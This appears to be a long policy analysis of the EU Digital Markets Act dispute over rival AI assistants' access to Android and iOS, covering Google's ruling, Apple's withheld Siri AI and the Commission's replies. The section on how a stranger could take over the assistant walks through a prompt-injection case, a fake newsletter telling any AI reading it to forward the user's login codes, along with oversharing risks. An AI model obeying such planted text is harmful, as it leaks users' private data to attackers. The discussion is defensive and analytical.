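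Google's main security argument also involves phone makers. Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, its statement on the day of the decision, that assistants already get access to Android safely because manufacturers help to vet them, and that the ruling removes this check. A manufacturer can study a partner's assistant before building it in, but the Commission's complaint was that developers without such a deal could not get this access.

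Google's Android security chiefs set out the detailed case on 5 August. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, welcomed certification but identified what they regard as three holes in it:

- Ambient data falls outside it, so any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen.
- Users must have a way to bypass certification and give an unvetted app powers such as screen automation. Scammers could talk people into doing so.
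- Outside certifiers could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google.

The first objection is the strongest. The Commission requires the same consent and user awareness for rivals as for Google, which should rule out the "hidden" recording that the two authors fear. But in its Q&A, the Commission does not explain why live access to the microphone and screen needs less vetting than changing the brightness, and it does not mention the bypass. The third objection looks overstated because, by Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals.

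Kleidermacher and Liderman also warn of prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email. An assistant with access to other apps could obey a stranger's email and send private files away. Gemini faces this danger too, so the argument for treating rivals differently depends on whether they defend against it less well. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that outsiders have weaker incentives to protect the phone, but they do not compare Gemini with other assistants. Their figures on scams support only the undisputed point that criminals target phones.

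The Commission's general reply is that users decide which assistant gets which access, that Google can still rely on the proviso to Article 6(7), and that the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, still apply. On 29 September Google announced an appeal, and its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the case is before the EU's General Court. Google's deadlines still apply during the appeal.

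### What rivals and Apple wanted

The Commission shows consultation responses to Google but does not publish them, so it is hard to know what rival AI developers asked for. The Semafor journalist Tom Chivers named OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral as likely winners. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, published its own response and urged the Commission to stand by the draft.

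Apple also published a response, on 13 May, that strongly criticised the draft (Apple, 2026). It argued that the draft reduced protection to consent screens, which people cannot manage sensibly when many apps want permanent and overlapping permissions. It also objected that Google would have no way to block a developer it knew was abusing access. Finally, Apple argued that Article 6(7) covers only existing features that the gatekeeper's own services use, and cannot oblige a company to build new features or support uses it does not pursue itself.

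The July decision partly addressed the security complaints by providing for certification and a power to suspend. Apple's submission therefore describes stricter rules than Google now faces, at least for the five restricted features.

### Gemini stayed on sale

Google kept offering Gemini in the EU throughout the case. The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* reported in April that Google was finishing the switch from Google Assistant to Gemini on Android. In July, the Commission still described Gemini as the assistant with privileged access.

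Some newer features are unavailable in Europe. Google limits screen automation to adults in the United States and Korea, according to its help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. Gemini Spark, which can carry out tasks on the web, reached more than 160 countries in July but not the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and Google gave no reason, according to The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026). The DMA does not apply in Switzerland or the UK, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

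The Commission ordered Google to share screen automation with rivals, though Gemini users in the EU apparently do not have the feature. If the duty to share covers features that are unavailable in the EU, keeping Siri AI off European iPhones may protect Apple less than the wording of Article 6(7) suggests. The Commission does not make clear in its Q&A whether rivals in the EU must get screen automation before Gemini has it there.

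In Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), Gruber writes that Google shipped first and asked forgiveness, whereas Apple is asking permission, and he thinks Google's strategy is the bad one in the EU. His headline wrongly states that the Commission ruled that Gemini's integration violates the DMA. Specification proceedings do not assess compliance, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) states. So far, shipping first has led to a great deal of engineering work and a lawsuit for Google, but no fine, and Gemini has stayed on the market.

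### What carries over to Apple

The decision binds only Google, but Article 6(7) imposes the same duty on Apple, and the Commission has shown how far it thinks that duty extends. It expects a rival assistant to be able to detect its own wake phrase, read the user's context, act in other apps and use the phone's computing power as well as the gatekeeper's own assistant can. Siri AI has close counterparts to most of these capabilities, including its wake phrase, the Spotlight index, screen reading and actions across apps. The Commission would very probably start from the same list in a decision on iOS.

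Apple could also reasonably ask for the same certification system. The Android case would give less support to Apple's own proposed safeguard, the Trusted System Agent, because developers that pass certification are then given access. However, the Commission left the exact technical design to Google, so Apple could conceivably use a different design for iOS, provided rivals' assistants work as well as Siri AI.

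Some of the Android measures would make little sense on an iPhone. Google has to make them work across many manufacturers' devices, while Apple designs both the hardware and the software and does not license iOS. Apple therefore doesn't have to coordinate with other phone makers, but this also means that no independent phone maker can vet an assistant or agree to build one in. An AI company that Apple rejects has no other route to deep access on iOS.

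The timetable is the part of the Android case least certain to apply to Apple. Google got a little over a year to open most features to rivals, and Gemini can keep using them in the meantime. But those features were largely in place when the Commission acted, and Google must share later additions to them immediately. Siri AI would be a new product on EU iPhones, so Apple cannot assume that the Commission would allow it the same head start.

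## June 2026: Apple's announcement and its security argument

On 8 June 2026, five weeks before the Android decision, Apple disclosed that it had offered to open iOS to rival assistants gradually over 18 months, with Siri AI already on sale, and that the Commission had refused. Apple defends the plan on security grounds. Its argument depends on whether a rival assistant with Siri AI's powers would be more dangerous than Siri AI.

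### What Apple announced

In its statement that day, Apple listed the main features that iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get: the app that keeps past Siri conversations, the expanded version of Visual Intelligence (which identifies things through the camera), the new writing tools and the Siri mode in the Camera app. Apple wrote that EU regulators had accepted none of the solutions it proposed over several months. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said he was deeply disappointed and hoped to bring Siri AI to the EU eventually. He said Apple would keep talking to the regulators but had no timeline because of their "refusal to engage constructively".

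Apple seems to have corrected an error in its statement soon after publication. According to the copy that the website MacDailyNews posted on 8 June, EU users would get Siri AI on the Apple Watch, which probably explains why 9to5Mac made the same mistake that day.

Apple executives followed up with a press briefing at the company's headquarters on 9 June. Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, said the Commission was asking Apple to run "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users, according to the Reuters report in The Star's *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say* (2026). Gruber, who attended, thought Apple had never been so strident about the DMA in public. He concluded that Siri AI would never come to EU iPhones unless one side gave way. But Apple had called for the law's repeal nine months earlier, so its tone changed less than he suggests.

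The most serious claim in Apple's statement is that regulators read the DMA as giving any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device, and the power to act on it without the user's continuing oversight, from the day Siri AI launches. Apple cited no document. The most detailed public guide to the Commission's position at the time was its April draft for Android, which gives Apple's description some support. The draft relied mainly on user consent and would have let assistants operate apps in the background. The final decision in July included a certification scheme and fits Apple's description less well.

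### The Trusted System Agent

Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let other assistants use the same features as Siri AI on devices in the EU. Apple's statement describes it in one sentence, so most of what is known about it comes from journalists.

The Financial Times, quoted by Gruber, described a layer of software between the data on the device and another company's AI model, which would let rivals use personal information without getting full access to it. *iPhones in EU ohne KI-Siri*, a report by the German news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, says rival models could fulfil a user's requests but would keep no data, much as Apple promises for Siri AI. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple would protect privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access.

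Apple has not explained whether it means a ban on keeping data, a limit on seeing it, or both. A rival that was only banned from keeping data could still read everything relevant to a request, as long as it deleted the data afterwards, but a limit on seeing data might block its access to messages entirely. It would then struggle to match Siri AI.

| Question about the Trusted System Agent | What Apple has disclosed |
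|---|---|
| What could a rival assistant do through it? | The same things as Siri AI |
| What would a rival receive? | Some personal information, but whether that means whole messages or only extracts is undisclosed |
| What would the agent hold back? | Full access to the user's data and, in dpa's account, the ability to keep any of it |
| Where would the rival's model run? | Undisclosed |
| Who would approve an action such as a payment? | Undisclosed |
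| Could a rival keep working in the background? | Undisclosed |
| Which companies could connect, and on what terms? | Undisclosed |
| Would Siri AI go through the agent too? | Undisclosed, though Apple describes it only as a route for other assistants |

Apple complains about AI acting without the user's "visibility and control", which suggests that the agent would show people what an assistant was doing and perhaps ask for their approval first, but Apple doesn't describe any such step. Gruber, who is generally sympathetic to Apple, would be surprised if the agent allowed everything the Commission requires on Android, such as unrestricted background work.

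Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of protected servers, is a working model for the ban on keeping data. Apple has since extended the system to Google's hardware. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, Federighi insisted that requests remain private and that nobody stores them. If technical controls are good enough to let a competitor's data centres process an iPhone owner's messages, they might also be good enough for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Those companies might not accept the controls, however, because they would have to run their models on machines they could not inspect.

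The two sides also disagree about how much Apple told the Commission. According to the Financial Times, Apple first raised the idea in November 2025. Gruber writes that Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels that winter to ask whether the agent would comply with the DMA if Apple built it. In his paraphrase, the Commission told Apple to build it first and said it would judge the result after hearing from competitors. Pixel Envy's *Apple’s ‘Trusted System Agent’ Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built* quotes a Commission official who told the Financial Times that Apple had offered no concrete proposal beyond the general concept.

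Gruber finds Apple more credible because its executives spoke on the record and the official did not. That is fair, but Apple could settle the matter by publishing the proposal, as it did with its long response on Android in May. Veale and Penfrat, two of the experts quoted in techyes' *Apple europe dma siri ai* (2026), said nobody can properly assess the plan while it remains private.

### What the 18 months were for

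Apple planned to launch Siri AI in the EU and roll out the agent gradually over 18 months. If that period had begun with the release of iOS 27 in September 2026, it would have ended in March 2028. Apple has not said when it would have begun, what rivals would have received on the first day, if anything, or in what order the rest would have followed. The Commission treats the plan as a request for an exemption from the law, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier described it in the statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026).

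Apple needed the time because it had not built the agent. It wanted assurances from the Commission before starting. Gruber thinks this is reasonable, because Apple could otherwise spend up to two years building a complex system for one market and then learn that it fails the test. *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), a blog post that also collects other people's reactions, replies that Apple's own App Store works the way Apple complains about. Apple doesn't approve an app that breaks the rules just because the developer promises to fix it later, and it doesn't tell developers in advance whether an app they might build would pass. The blogger has a little sympathy for Apple, since building something that a regulator may reject is risky.

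Under the law, Apple could ask the Commission for a specification decision to reduce that risk. If it had asked in November 2025 and the Commission had agreed promptly, Apple would have had its answer, under the six-month limit, around the time it announced Siri AI. Apple does not mention such a request in its statement.

The 18-month period has some precedent. It is the longest development time that the Commission allowed Apple for complex access requests in March 2025, and Google got a little over a year for most of the Android features. But Bostoen, another expert quoted by techyes, questioned why Apple needed that long. He argued that the interoperability requirements were predictable and that Apple should have dealt with them while developing Siri AI. In June 2024, three months after the DMA's duties began to apply to iOS, Apple had promised a Siri with most of these abilities, so it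 had at least two years' notice.

It is also unclear whether anyone at Apple is still building the agent. Joswiak told the French technology site Numerama that no Apple engineers were then working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors, according to a machine translation in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. The same week, dpa reported that the plan was still a possibility, and Apple promised in its statement to "continue working" on an EU release. All three can be true if Apple was negotiating but had stopped engineering work, in which case the 18 months had not begun.

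### Booking a table in three ways

Suppose Ana texts Marta about a restaurant, and a week later Marta asks her phone to book a table there for four on Friday. Apple advertises that Siri AI can find the restaurant. The booking step described here is a reconstruction from what Apple has published about Siri AI's design, and the intermediary's role in it is partly guesswork.

With Siri AI, software on the phone searches the index of Marta's content and finds Ana's text. If the request needs a larger model, the phone sends the relevant text to Apple's protected servers, which return an answer and keep nothing. Siri AI then calls the booking function in a restaurant app, passing on the name of the place, the time and the number of guests. The booking company gets the same information it would get from any customer, and no company keeps Ana's message.

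Siri AI may not do all of this reliably yet. According to Ara's *Digits and trinkets*, it did useful things in Apple's demonstrations, such as retrieving an address from an old message or a reservation code during a call to an airline, but it fell short on chains of more complex actions. Federighi said it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks, Axios reported.

If Marta asks ChatGPT instead and it has to go through the Trusted System Agent, the result depends on how Apple builds the agent. In one version, Apple's software searches and gives ChatGPT only the name of the restaurant. *No Siri AI in EU* quotes the developer Kyle Howells on a similar request, for directions to a place where a friend had suggested swimming. He objected that such a layer leaves the clever part to Apple's model. Ana may have written only that "the place by the harbour has finally reopened". If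 Apple's search doesn't connect that message with dinner, ChatGPT cannot do better, however good its own model is.

In the other version, the agent passes ChatGPT a batch of messages likely to be relevant, which ChatGPT can read but not keep. This is closer to what dpa described. Rivals could then compete on how well they understand Marta's messages but could not use them to build up a memory of her friends and tastes. In both versions, the agent would presumably pass the booking on to the restaurant app, perhaps after asking Marta to confirm.

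With direct access, Marta lets ChatGPT search her messages itself. It reads the conversation with Ana, probably on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI may keep the text as far as its terms and the GDPR allow. ChatGPT might also find in another conversation that one of the guests is vegetarian, and suggest somewhere else. It books through the app's own function or by operating the app as Marta would. She gets the most capable of the three assistants, but a second company now holds messages from friends who never agreed to that.

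### How a stranger could take over the assistant

All three routes are open to prompt injection when the assistant also reads text from strangers. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone could send Marta a fake restaurant newsletter containing a line that tells any AI reading it to forward her most recent login codes. When she asks about dinner weeks later, the assistant retrieves the newsletter along with Ana's text and may follow the stranger's instruction as if Marta had given it.

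The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed this risk on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) the day after Apple's announcement. His test was the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions: the AI can see private data, it reads content that strangers can influence, and it can send information out. Siri AI meets all three because it searches messages and email, anyone can email its owner, and it can send messages. Green called agents of this kind a nightmare case.

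Willison (2026) pointed out that Siri AI can probably read information directly from the screen, so apps need no special code to work with it. This could also give attackers another way to reach the model, through hostile text in any open app or web page.

There is good evidence that such attacks work, but it gives little idea of how often they succeed. Green writes that even leading models still commonly fall for simple injections. He also notes that OpenAI had just introduced a "lockdown mode" that restricts ChatGPT's web searches, because a search could leak sensitive documents. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a flaw in Microsoft software that could leak data through the request for an image. The software loaded the image automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything and saw nothing on the screen. Microsoft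 fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Apple's statement refers to security researchers who have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or alter files and account settings. Apple named no researchers and gave no figures. It also did not compare its assistant's defences with those of its rivals, and Google's security chiefs made no such comparison for Android either.

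A commenter on Green's post suggested that Siri AI might be safer because its models have no access to the open internet and get their general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains. The commenter had lost track of the sources for this. Such a design would remove one route for stealing data, but data could still leave through messages and calendar invitations, both of which Green had named. Ara reports that Apple's new software can log in to websites for the user and replace weak passwords, so at least one part of the system can go online and change account settings.

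The Trusted System Agent would help against the newsletter attack only if it checked the actions the assistant tried to take, and Apple has not described such a check. If Apple's software did the searching and returned only an answer, Apple's model would read the stranger's instruction and be at risk instead of the rival's. If the rival read the messages itself, a ban on keeping data would not stop it from forwarding the login codes, because the theft happens while the assistant is working.

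### Risks that rivals add and risks that Siri AI shares

Apple's argument conflates the danger that the company behind an assistant will misuse what it sees with the danger that an outsider will hijack the assistant. Apple has a good answer to the first danger for its own product, since Green believes that its servers probably do prevent Apple and Google from accessing users' data. But he stresses that such protection works only against the company running the servers. It doesn't protect users from an assistant that a stranger has tricked, or one that its designers have told to share too much.

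Green's example of oversharing is a business dinner for six. The assistant has access to the fact that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper and, from a private conversation, that he is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it might send thirty facts about the guests to a search engine, because that is the quickest way to get a good answer. This information would leak without an attack or any failure of the private server. How much leaks depends on how the company designed the assistant, and this applies to Apple too.

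The risk that rivals most clearly add is that the provider could misuse its access. Joswiak warned Numerama that a third party could read all of a user's messages, delete photos and act in apps without the user's knowledge, and Apple suggested that advertisers would use AI to get the data. A company that makes its money from advertising would have a strong motive to learn from private conversations. Green makes the same point about Meta, Google and whoever runs Apple's advertising business.

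The number of assistants also matters, and this seems to me the stronger part of Apple's case. With Siri AI alone, an iPhone owner would have one assistant with access to their messages to worry about. Each additional assistant is another place from which those messages can leak. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong security teams, but Article 6(7) is not reserved for large companies, so a careless start-up or a fraudster with a convincing chatbot could ask for the same access.

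How much danger this adds depends on what rivals can already reach. *No Siri AI in EU*, written by a blogger, points out that people can install email and calendar apps with AI built in, and that such an email app logs in to the mail server itself, which gives it more power than it would need to search messages stored on the phone. Opening the iPhone's index would therefore add little danger for email and calendars, and might even reduce it. Access to text messages, the contents of the screen and control over other apps would be a larger change, because an ordinary iPhone app can't get any of these today.

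The Mac is a more awkward comparison for Apple, which offers Siri AI there in the EU on a system that Pixel Envy describes as relatively unrestricted. A Mac owner can already let another company's app read the whole disk, including stored messages, and control other programs. Apple has allowed this for years without calling it an experiment on its users, though it could reply that far more people carry an iPhone and have come to expect a more closed device.

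Apple's own reading of Article 6(7) also weakens its complaint about unsupervised action. In its response on Android, the company argued that the article covers only features that the gatekeeper's own services use. On that reading, Apple would have to let rivals act without the user's oversight only if Siri AI does so too, in which case the risk already exists with Siri AI. Apple can still argue that it would use the same power more carefully than others would, but the Commission rejected that kind of argument in March 2025.

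### What permissions, vetting and consent could do

Consent is the Commission's main safeguard, and it works well against the first danger. Marta can decide whether she trusts OpenAI with her messages, and Howells would accept a prominent warning, a settings screen and even a restart of the phone before an assistant got that access. Consent does much less against hijacking, because Marta cannot judge in advance whether an assistant will recognize a fake newsletter, and Ana has no say. Apple also reasonably objects that people cannot sensibly manage many overlapping permissions.

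Narrower permissions would help more, because they can remove one of the three conditions in Willison's test. An assistant that can read messages but cannot send anything or load anything from the web has no obvious way to pass on Marta's login codes, but it also cannot book her a table. As a compromise, the phone could let an assistant send only certain details to certain apps, such as a time and a number of guests to a restaurant app. That would work for common tasks but not for unusual ones, where a better assistant would be most valuable.

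Asking the user to confirm each action would catch an unwanted payment or a strange message to an unknown number, but it would not have caught the Microsoft flaw, which leaked data without anything appearing on the screen. People also tend to approve requests without reading them when they get many.

Vetting, which Google may now require for some features on Android, works best against careless and fraudulent developers. One commenter under *No Siri AI in EU* thought Apple could simply review each assistant and reject any that fell short of its own privacy standard. Vetting cannot guarantee that an assistant will resist every injection attack, and nobody can guarantee that for Siri AI either. But Apple could use it to require developers to fix flaws quickly, and to cut off an assistant that attackers were exploiting.

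The Trusted System Agent could be a sensible place to enforce all of this. It could record what each assistant read, limit what the assistant sent out and ask for confirmation before a payment. Apple could defend the agent more easily under the DMA if Siri AI also had to pass through it, because any fault that slowed down ChatGPT would slow down Siri AI too. In *No Siri AI in EU*, a blogger expects Siri AI to bypass the agent and compares it with BrowserEngineKit, the toolkit Apple made so that other companies could run their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU. Apple's own browser doesn't rely on that toolkit, so Apple has less reason to make the toolkit work well.

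## June to August 2026: the Commission's reply

The Commission answered Apple within a day, at its regular briefing in Brussels on 9 June. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI, because nothing in the DMA stops the company from introducing a new product. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports his account of the talks, in which Apple asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and the Commission refused because other AI agents would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Regnier pointed out that Siri AI was "powered by Google". He said the Commission would not grant an exemption, just as a police officer would not excuse a driver from the speed limit.

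Regnier repeated most of this in a LinkedIn statement, which Gruber reproduced on 12 June. Regnier added that people who like Apple's products as they are can keep using them, and that the DMA will let everyone else use another AI agent. This has not yet happened on the iPhone.

### Where the two accounts differ

Gruber thought Regnier's statement did not contradict Apple at all, which is true of the main events. Both sides accept that they talked, that Apple wanted about 18 months and that the Commission said no. They disagree about what Apple offered in the talks and how the 18 months would have affected rivals.

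| Subject | Apple's account | The Commission's account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before June | Several months of proposals | "A few contacts" |
| The 18 months | Time to open iOS gradually, with Siri AI already on sale | An exemption from the interoperability duty |
| The Commission's answer | No | No |
| Apple's technical solution | Designed, and presented in detail | A general concept at most |
| Rivals during the 18 months | Growing access | No equal chance |
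| Cause of the delay | The DMA, as regulators interpret it | Apple's own choice |

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) uses the term "gradual rollout", which in law means much the same as "exemption". Apple would have needed the Commission to overlook the difference for as long as Siri AI could search messages and ChatGPT could not. But if Apple had kept to its plan, rivals would have gained access during the period, so Regnier's claim that they would have had no equal chance fits the beginning better than the end. The Commission has also been inconsistent about the period's length. Regnier said "at least 18 months" at the briefing, according to the transcript in Pixel Envy, but "18 months" on LinkedIn.

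The Commission's complaint about Apple's solution has also shifted. On 9 June Regnier said that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards, which suggests that officials had seen enough to judge them. That week a spokesperson said that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions", according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026). By 1 July an official had told the Financial Times that Apple had given no details beyond a general concept. These statements could all be true if Apple presented an outline that officials disliked, but objecting to a design is different from saying that Apple never supplied one.

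Apple's proposal is not public, but the response it published to the Android consultation on 13 May briefly describes what looks like the same idea. Apple suggested that rival assistants send their requests to an "AI-native trusted OS agent", which would carry out the permitted operations. Users could summon a rival assistant in the same ways as the phone's own, and it would have an equivalent place in the interface. It would not get "raw access" to personal context, data on the device or actions across apps.

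The description is one paragraph long and gives no technical interface, list of functions or date, so the official's phrase "general concept" seems fair, although Apple may have shown the Commission much more in private. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, found it strange that the two sides were still stuck at this stage nearly four years after the law took effect. He wrote, in a post quoted in *No Siri AI in EU*, that either the Commission was misdescribing Apple's efforts or Apple's representatives needed to be far better prepared.

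### The call between Cook and Virkkunen

On 30 June Tim Cook, then Apple's outgoing chief executive, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital rules. Two people familiar with the talks told the Financial Times, in a report Gruber quotes, that they discussed how Apple could launch the new Siri in Europe without being fined. An EU spokesperson described a "constructive exchange on topics of common interest, on which the work continues".

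Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that both sides called the conversation constructive, but neither disclosed any agreement. Stanciuc concluded from the language that they had agreed on very little. The call did change the tone from three weeks earlier, when Apple's marketing chief had accused the Commission of wanting to experiment on Europeans and Regnier had compared Apple to a speeding driver.

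Commission officials told the Financial Times that they had received hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of depriving Europeans of a new technology, and that a spokesperson had received abuse, including several death threats. Gruber wrote that the authorities should pursue any credible threats, but he thought officials were seeking sympathy over an unpopular policy. Heer suspected that Apple's strategy was to have its customers press the EU to change the rules. If so, it had not worked by August, when the Commission still called the exemption illegal.

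### The question-and-answer page

The Commission's fullest public answer is an undated entry, on its DMA page for citizens, about whether the law has stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI in the EU. Lefebvre discussed the entry on 18 August and found it rather different from Apple's account.

The European Commission writes there that Apple must, if the user consents, give third parties access to features equivalent to those it gives its own products, including Siri. It does not list the features or mention the Trusted System Agent by name. Elsewhere on the page, it states the duty more broadly, saying that every feature the operating system controls must be interoperable.

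The Commission writes that companies must roll out new products "in compliance with the law". In a more general answer, it says that gatekeepers have to find a way to launch a feature and comply "at the same time". Apple therefore has to provide access at launch, with no extra time to build it. The Commission does not explain what would count as access at launch. Apple might only need to publish a finished interface, even if no rival has used it yet, or it might have to wait until at least one other assistant works as well as Siri AI, which might take months longer and would depend on another company's engineers.

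User consent is the only safeguard the Commission mentions in its answer about Siri AI. Further down the page, in an answer about the March 2025 decisions, the Commission repeats that gatekeepers may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect integrity. It does not say whether Apple could certify rival assistants, as the July decision allows Google to do. In late August the page still described the Android case as unfinished.

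The Commission says it refused what it now calls an exemption of "18+ months" because the exemption would break the law and might have entrenched Apple's position in a young market, which is what the DMA exists to prevent. An assistant does gain from launching first, because people get used to it and build up a history of conversations. The Commission doesn't estimate this effect, and doesn't need to, because the DMA sets duties in advance. But Gemini has the same advantage on Android until August 2027, which the Commission accepted to allow an orderly transition.

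The Commission also goes too far in calling it "incorrect" that Apple withheld Siri AI because of the DMA. The law does not prohibit a launch, and the decision was Apple's, but the DMA is very probably the reason Apple made it, as the release on the Mac suggests.

An older entry on the page describes a similar dispute that ended quickly. In February 2024 Apple announced that it would remove web apps from iPhone home screens in the EU because supporting them with other companies' browser engines raised complex security and privacy concerns. After discussions with the Commission, it dropped the plan on 1 March. The Commission writes that the DMA neither required nor justified the removal. Apple could reverse that decision by leaving a working function in place, whereas Siri AI would need an interface for rivals that does not exist yet.

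### Does the duty apply from the first day?

The wording of Article 6(7) favours the Commission. Apple must give rivals access to the features that "are available to" its own services, and Siri AI's features would become available to Apple on EU iPhones the day it launched there. Apple's six-month period to comply for iOS ended on 7 March 2024, according to the timeline in FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026), and no provision starts a new period when a company adds a feature.

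According to its *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), the Commission applied the same logic to new functions of the nine connectivity features. That decision does not cover AI assistants, but it is the clearest sign of how the Commission interprets the article.

Apple's best counter-argument is that the other decision of the same day sets a 24-month limit for developers' requests, longer than the 18 months the Commission refused. But that decision does not say that Apple's duty is suspended while a request is pending, and the Commission in effect rejected that reading for Siri AI when it refused the 18 months. Apple would also find it awkward to rely on a decision it is asking a court to annul.

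Apple also disputes what counts as a feature. In its May response, it accused the Commission of treating the same software both as a feature that rivals may use and as a service that benefits from such features. If the system orchestrator is part of Siri AI, Apple could argue that OpenAI should build its own. That might protect the orchestrator, but OpenAI would still need access to messages, which is a feature of the operating system on almost any reading. OpenAI could write its own search index for messages, but it would have nothing to put in it because iOS does not let its app read them.

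No EU court has ruled on when the duty begins for a new feature.

### Would an intermediary or a staged opening count as a safeguard?

Article 6(7) does not rule out an intermediary. The proviso on integrity allows "measures" without limiting their form, and the Commission has come to insist less on particular technical designs. In its April draft for Android, the Commission required Google to create or open an interface through which rivals could register their wake words. In July, Wolters Kluwer notes, it asked only that rivals be able to register them. An assistant that had to go through Apple's software could meet a similar standard if it worked as well as Siri AI.

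Apple wants to limit what third-party assistants receive. If ChatGPT gets only the extracts that Apple's agent selects, it has a weaker feature than Siri AI, and Apple must show that sharing the whole conversation would compromise the integrity of the phone. Apple would need evidence that others can check, because the Commission has already ruled out mere distrust of third parties as a justification.

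Apple must also show that no milder measure would work, and the Android decision has made this harder. Certification gives a vetted assistant full access, so Apple would need to explain why vetting is enough on Android but not on iOS. It could correctly answer that certification doesn't stop prompt injection, and add that iOS users expect tighter control. A regulator might accept some of this reasoning for payments or sending messages, but seems less likely to accept it for every search of a user's email.

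A staged opening fits the proviso less well. The proviso protects the system against harm from interoperability, and the time Apple needs to write software is not a harm of that kind. Apple could argue that opening the less dangerous functions first and testing each one is the most careful approach, but this would be more convincing if Siri AI followed the same steps. For example, Apple could have launched it in the EU with web answers and writing tools, and added the search of personal messages once rivals could offer it too. Apple mentioned no such plan in its June statement. Siri AI would have launched first, and rivals would have caught up later.

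The courts have not tested the proviso either. In its designation case, Apple challenged Article 6(7) partly under the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. FSFE intervened in support of the Commission, and says the European Parliament, the Council, France and an industry group, the Coalition for App Fairness, also supported it. In July the General Court dismissed the case without examining whether the article was lawful. Apple then had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

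The two later cases listed by MLex are more likely to produce an answer. In one, Apple is challenging the decision on connected devices, which contains the Commission's strict reading of "integrity". If the court finds that reading too narrow, Apple will have more room for an intermediary.

### Can the Commission grant an exemption?

Regnier was right on this point. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 9 DMA* sets out conditions for a suspension that Apple would not meet, since Apple chose to build Siri AI and its European business can evidently survive without it on the iPhone. The separate exemption for public health or public security looks no more promising, because the risk Apple describes is mainly to individual users' data.

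Apple had made a similar request after the March 2025 decision, when it asked the Commission to waive five of its nine obligations on connected devices. The Commission refused on 4 August 2025 and published its decision on 19 September, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects Apple’s requests for annulment of interoperability decisions*. According to MLex's *Apple sees EU Commission reject waiver request* (2025), the Commission held that only exceptional circumstances could justify a waiver and that Apple was merely trying to get most of the original decision withdrawn. If Apple first proposed its intermediary in November 2025, as the Financial Times reports, it had known for months how the Commission would treat a request for more time.

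The comparison with a speed limit works less well for the content of the duty, because Article 6(7) doesn't state a precise limit. The Commission decides what the article means for a given feature, and when it does so in a specification decision, it also sets deadlines. Google got until August 2027 through such a decision. If Apple had requested one under Article 8(3), it would have had to submit a reasoned description of the intermediary, including a version that the Commission could share with competitors, so the dispute over how detailed its proposal was could hardly have arisen.

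Apple had reasons not to request specification proceedings. It wrote in May that they are too short for a technology as complex and fast-moving as AI, and that applying the Android measures to iOS would be unlawful. A request might well have led to similar measures. The Commission could also have opened proceedings itself, but chose to keep talking.

### Who outsiders blame

The Commission's page gives good support to Gruber's complaint that the Commission won't approve a design in advance. Meta introduced a new advertising option in November 2024 to comply with the DMA, and the Commission writes that it has not endorsed the option and is still assessing it. The developer Jack Wellborn, quoted in *No Siri AI in EU*, adds that nobody has offered an obvious solution for features such as iPhone Mirroring. But Meta launched its option despite similar uncertainty, and Apple could have reduced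 its own uncertainty with a request under Article 8(3).

Gruber also argues that the policy brings Europeans "zero benefit", since Apple loses little by withholding Siri AI and its customers are stuck with the old Siri. *No Siri AI in EU* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that if Apple and Google can both give European customers a worse product without fear of losing them to a rival phone maker, the market or the legislation has failed, and customers are perhaps being used as bargaining chips.

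Markeviciute (2026), writing in Euronews, asks for measurable benefits to consumers and company founders. The Commission can offer one example. Mozilla reported that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA forced Apple to show users a choice of browsers. *Who holds the key?*, a newsletter essay, explains why this may not carry over to assistants. It compares a browser to someone with a few keys and an AI assistant to someone with a master key, so equal access would mean giving rivals access to a good part of the iPhone. The essay also points out that Apple's intermediary would eventually have given rivals access too, through Apple's own checkpoint. Apple therefore objects to the conditions and timing more than to the principle.

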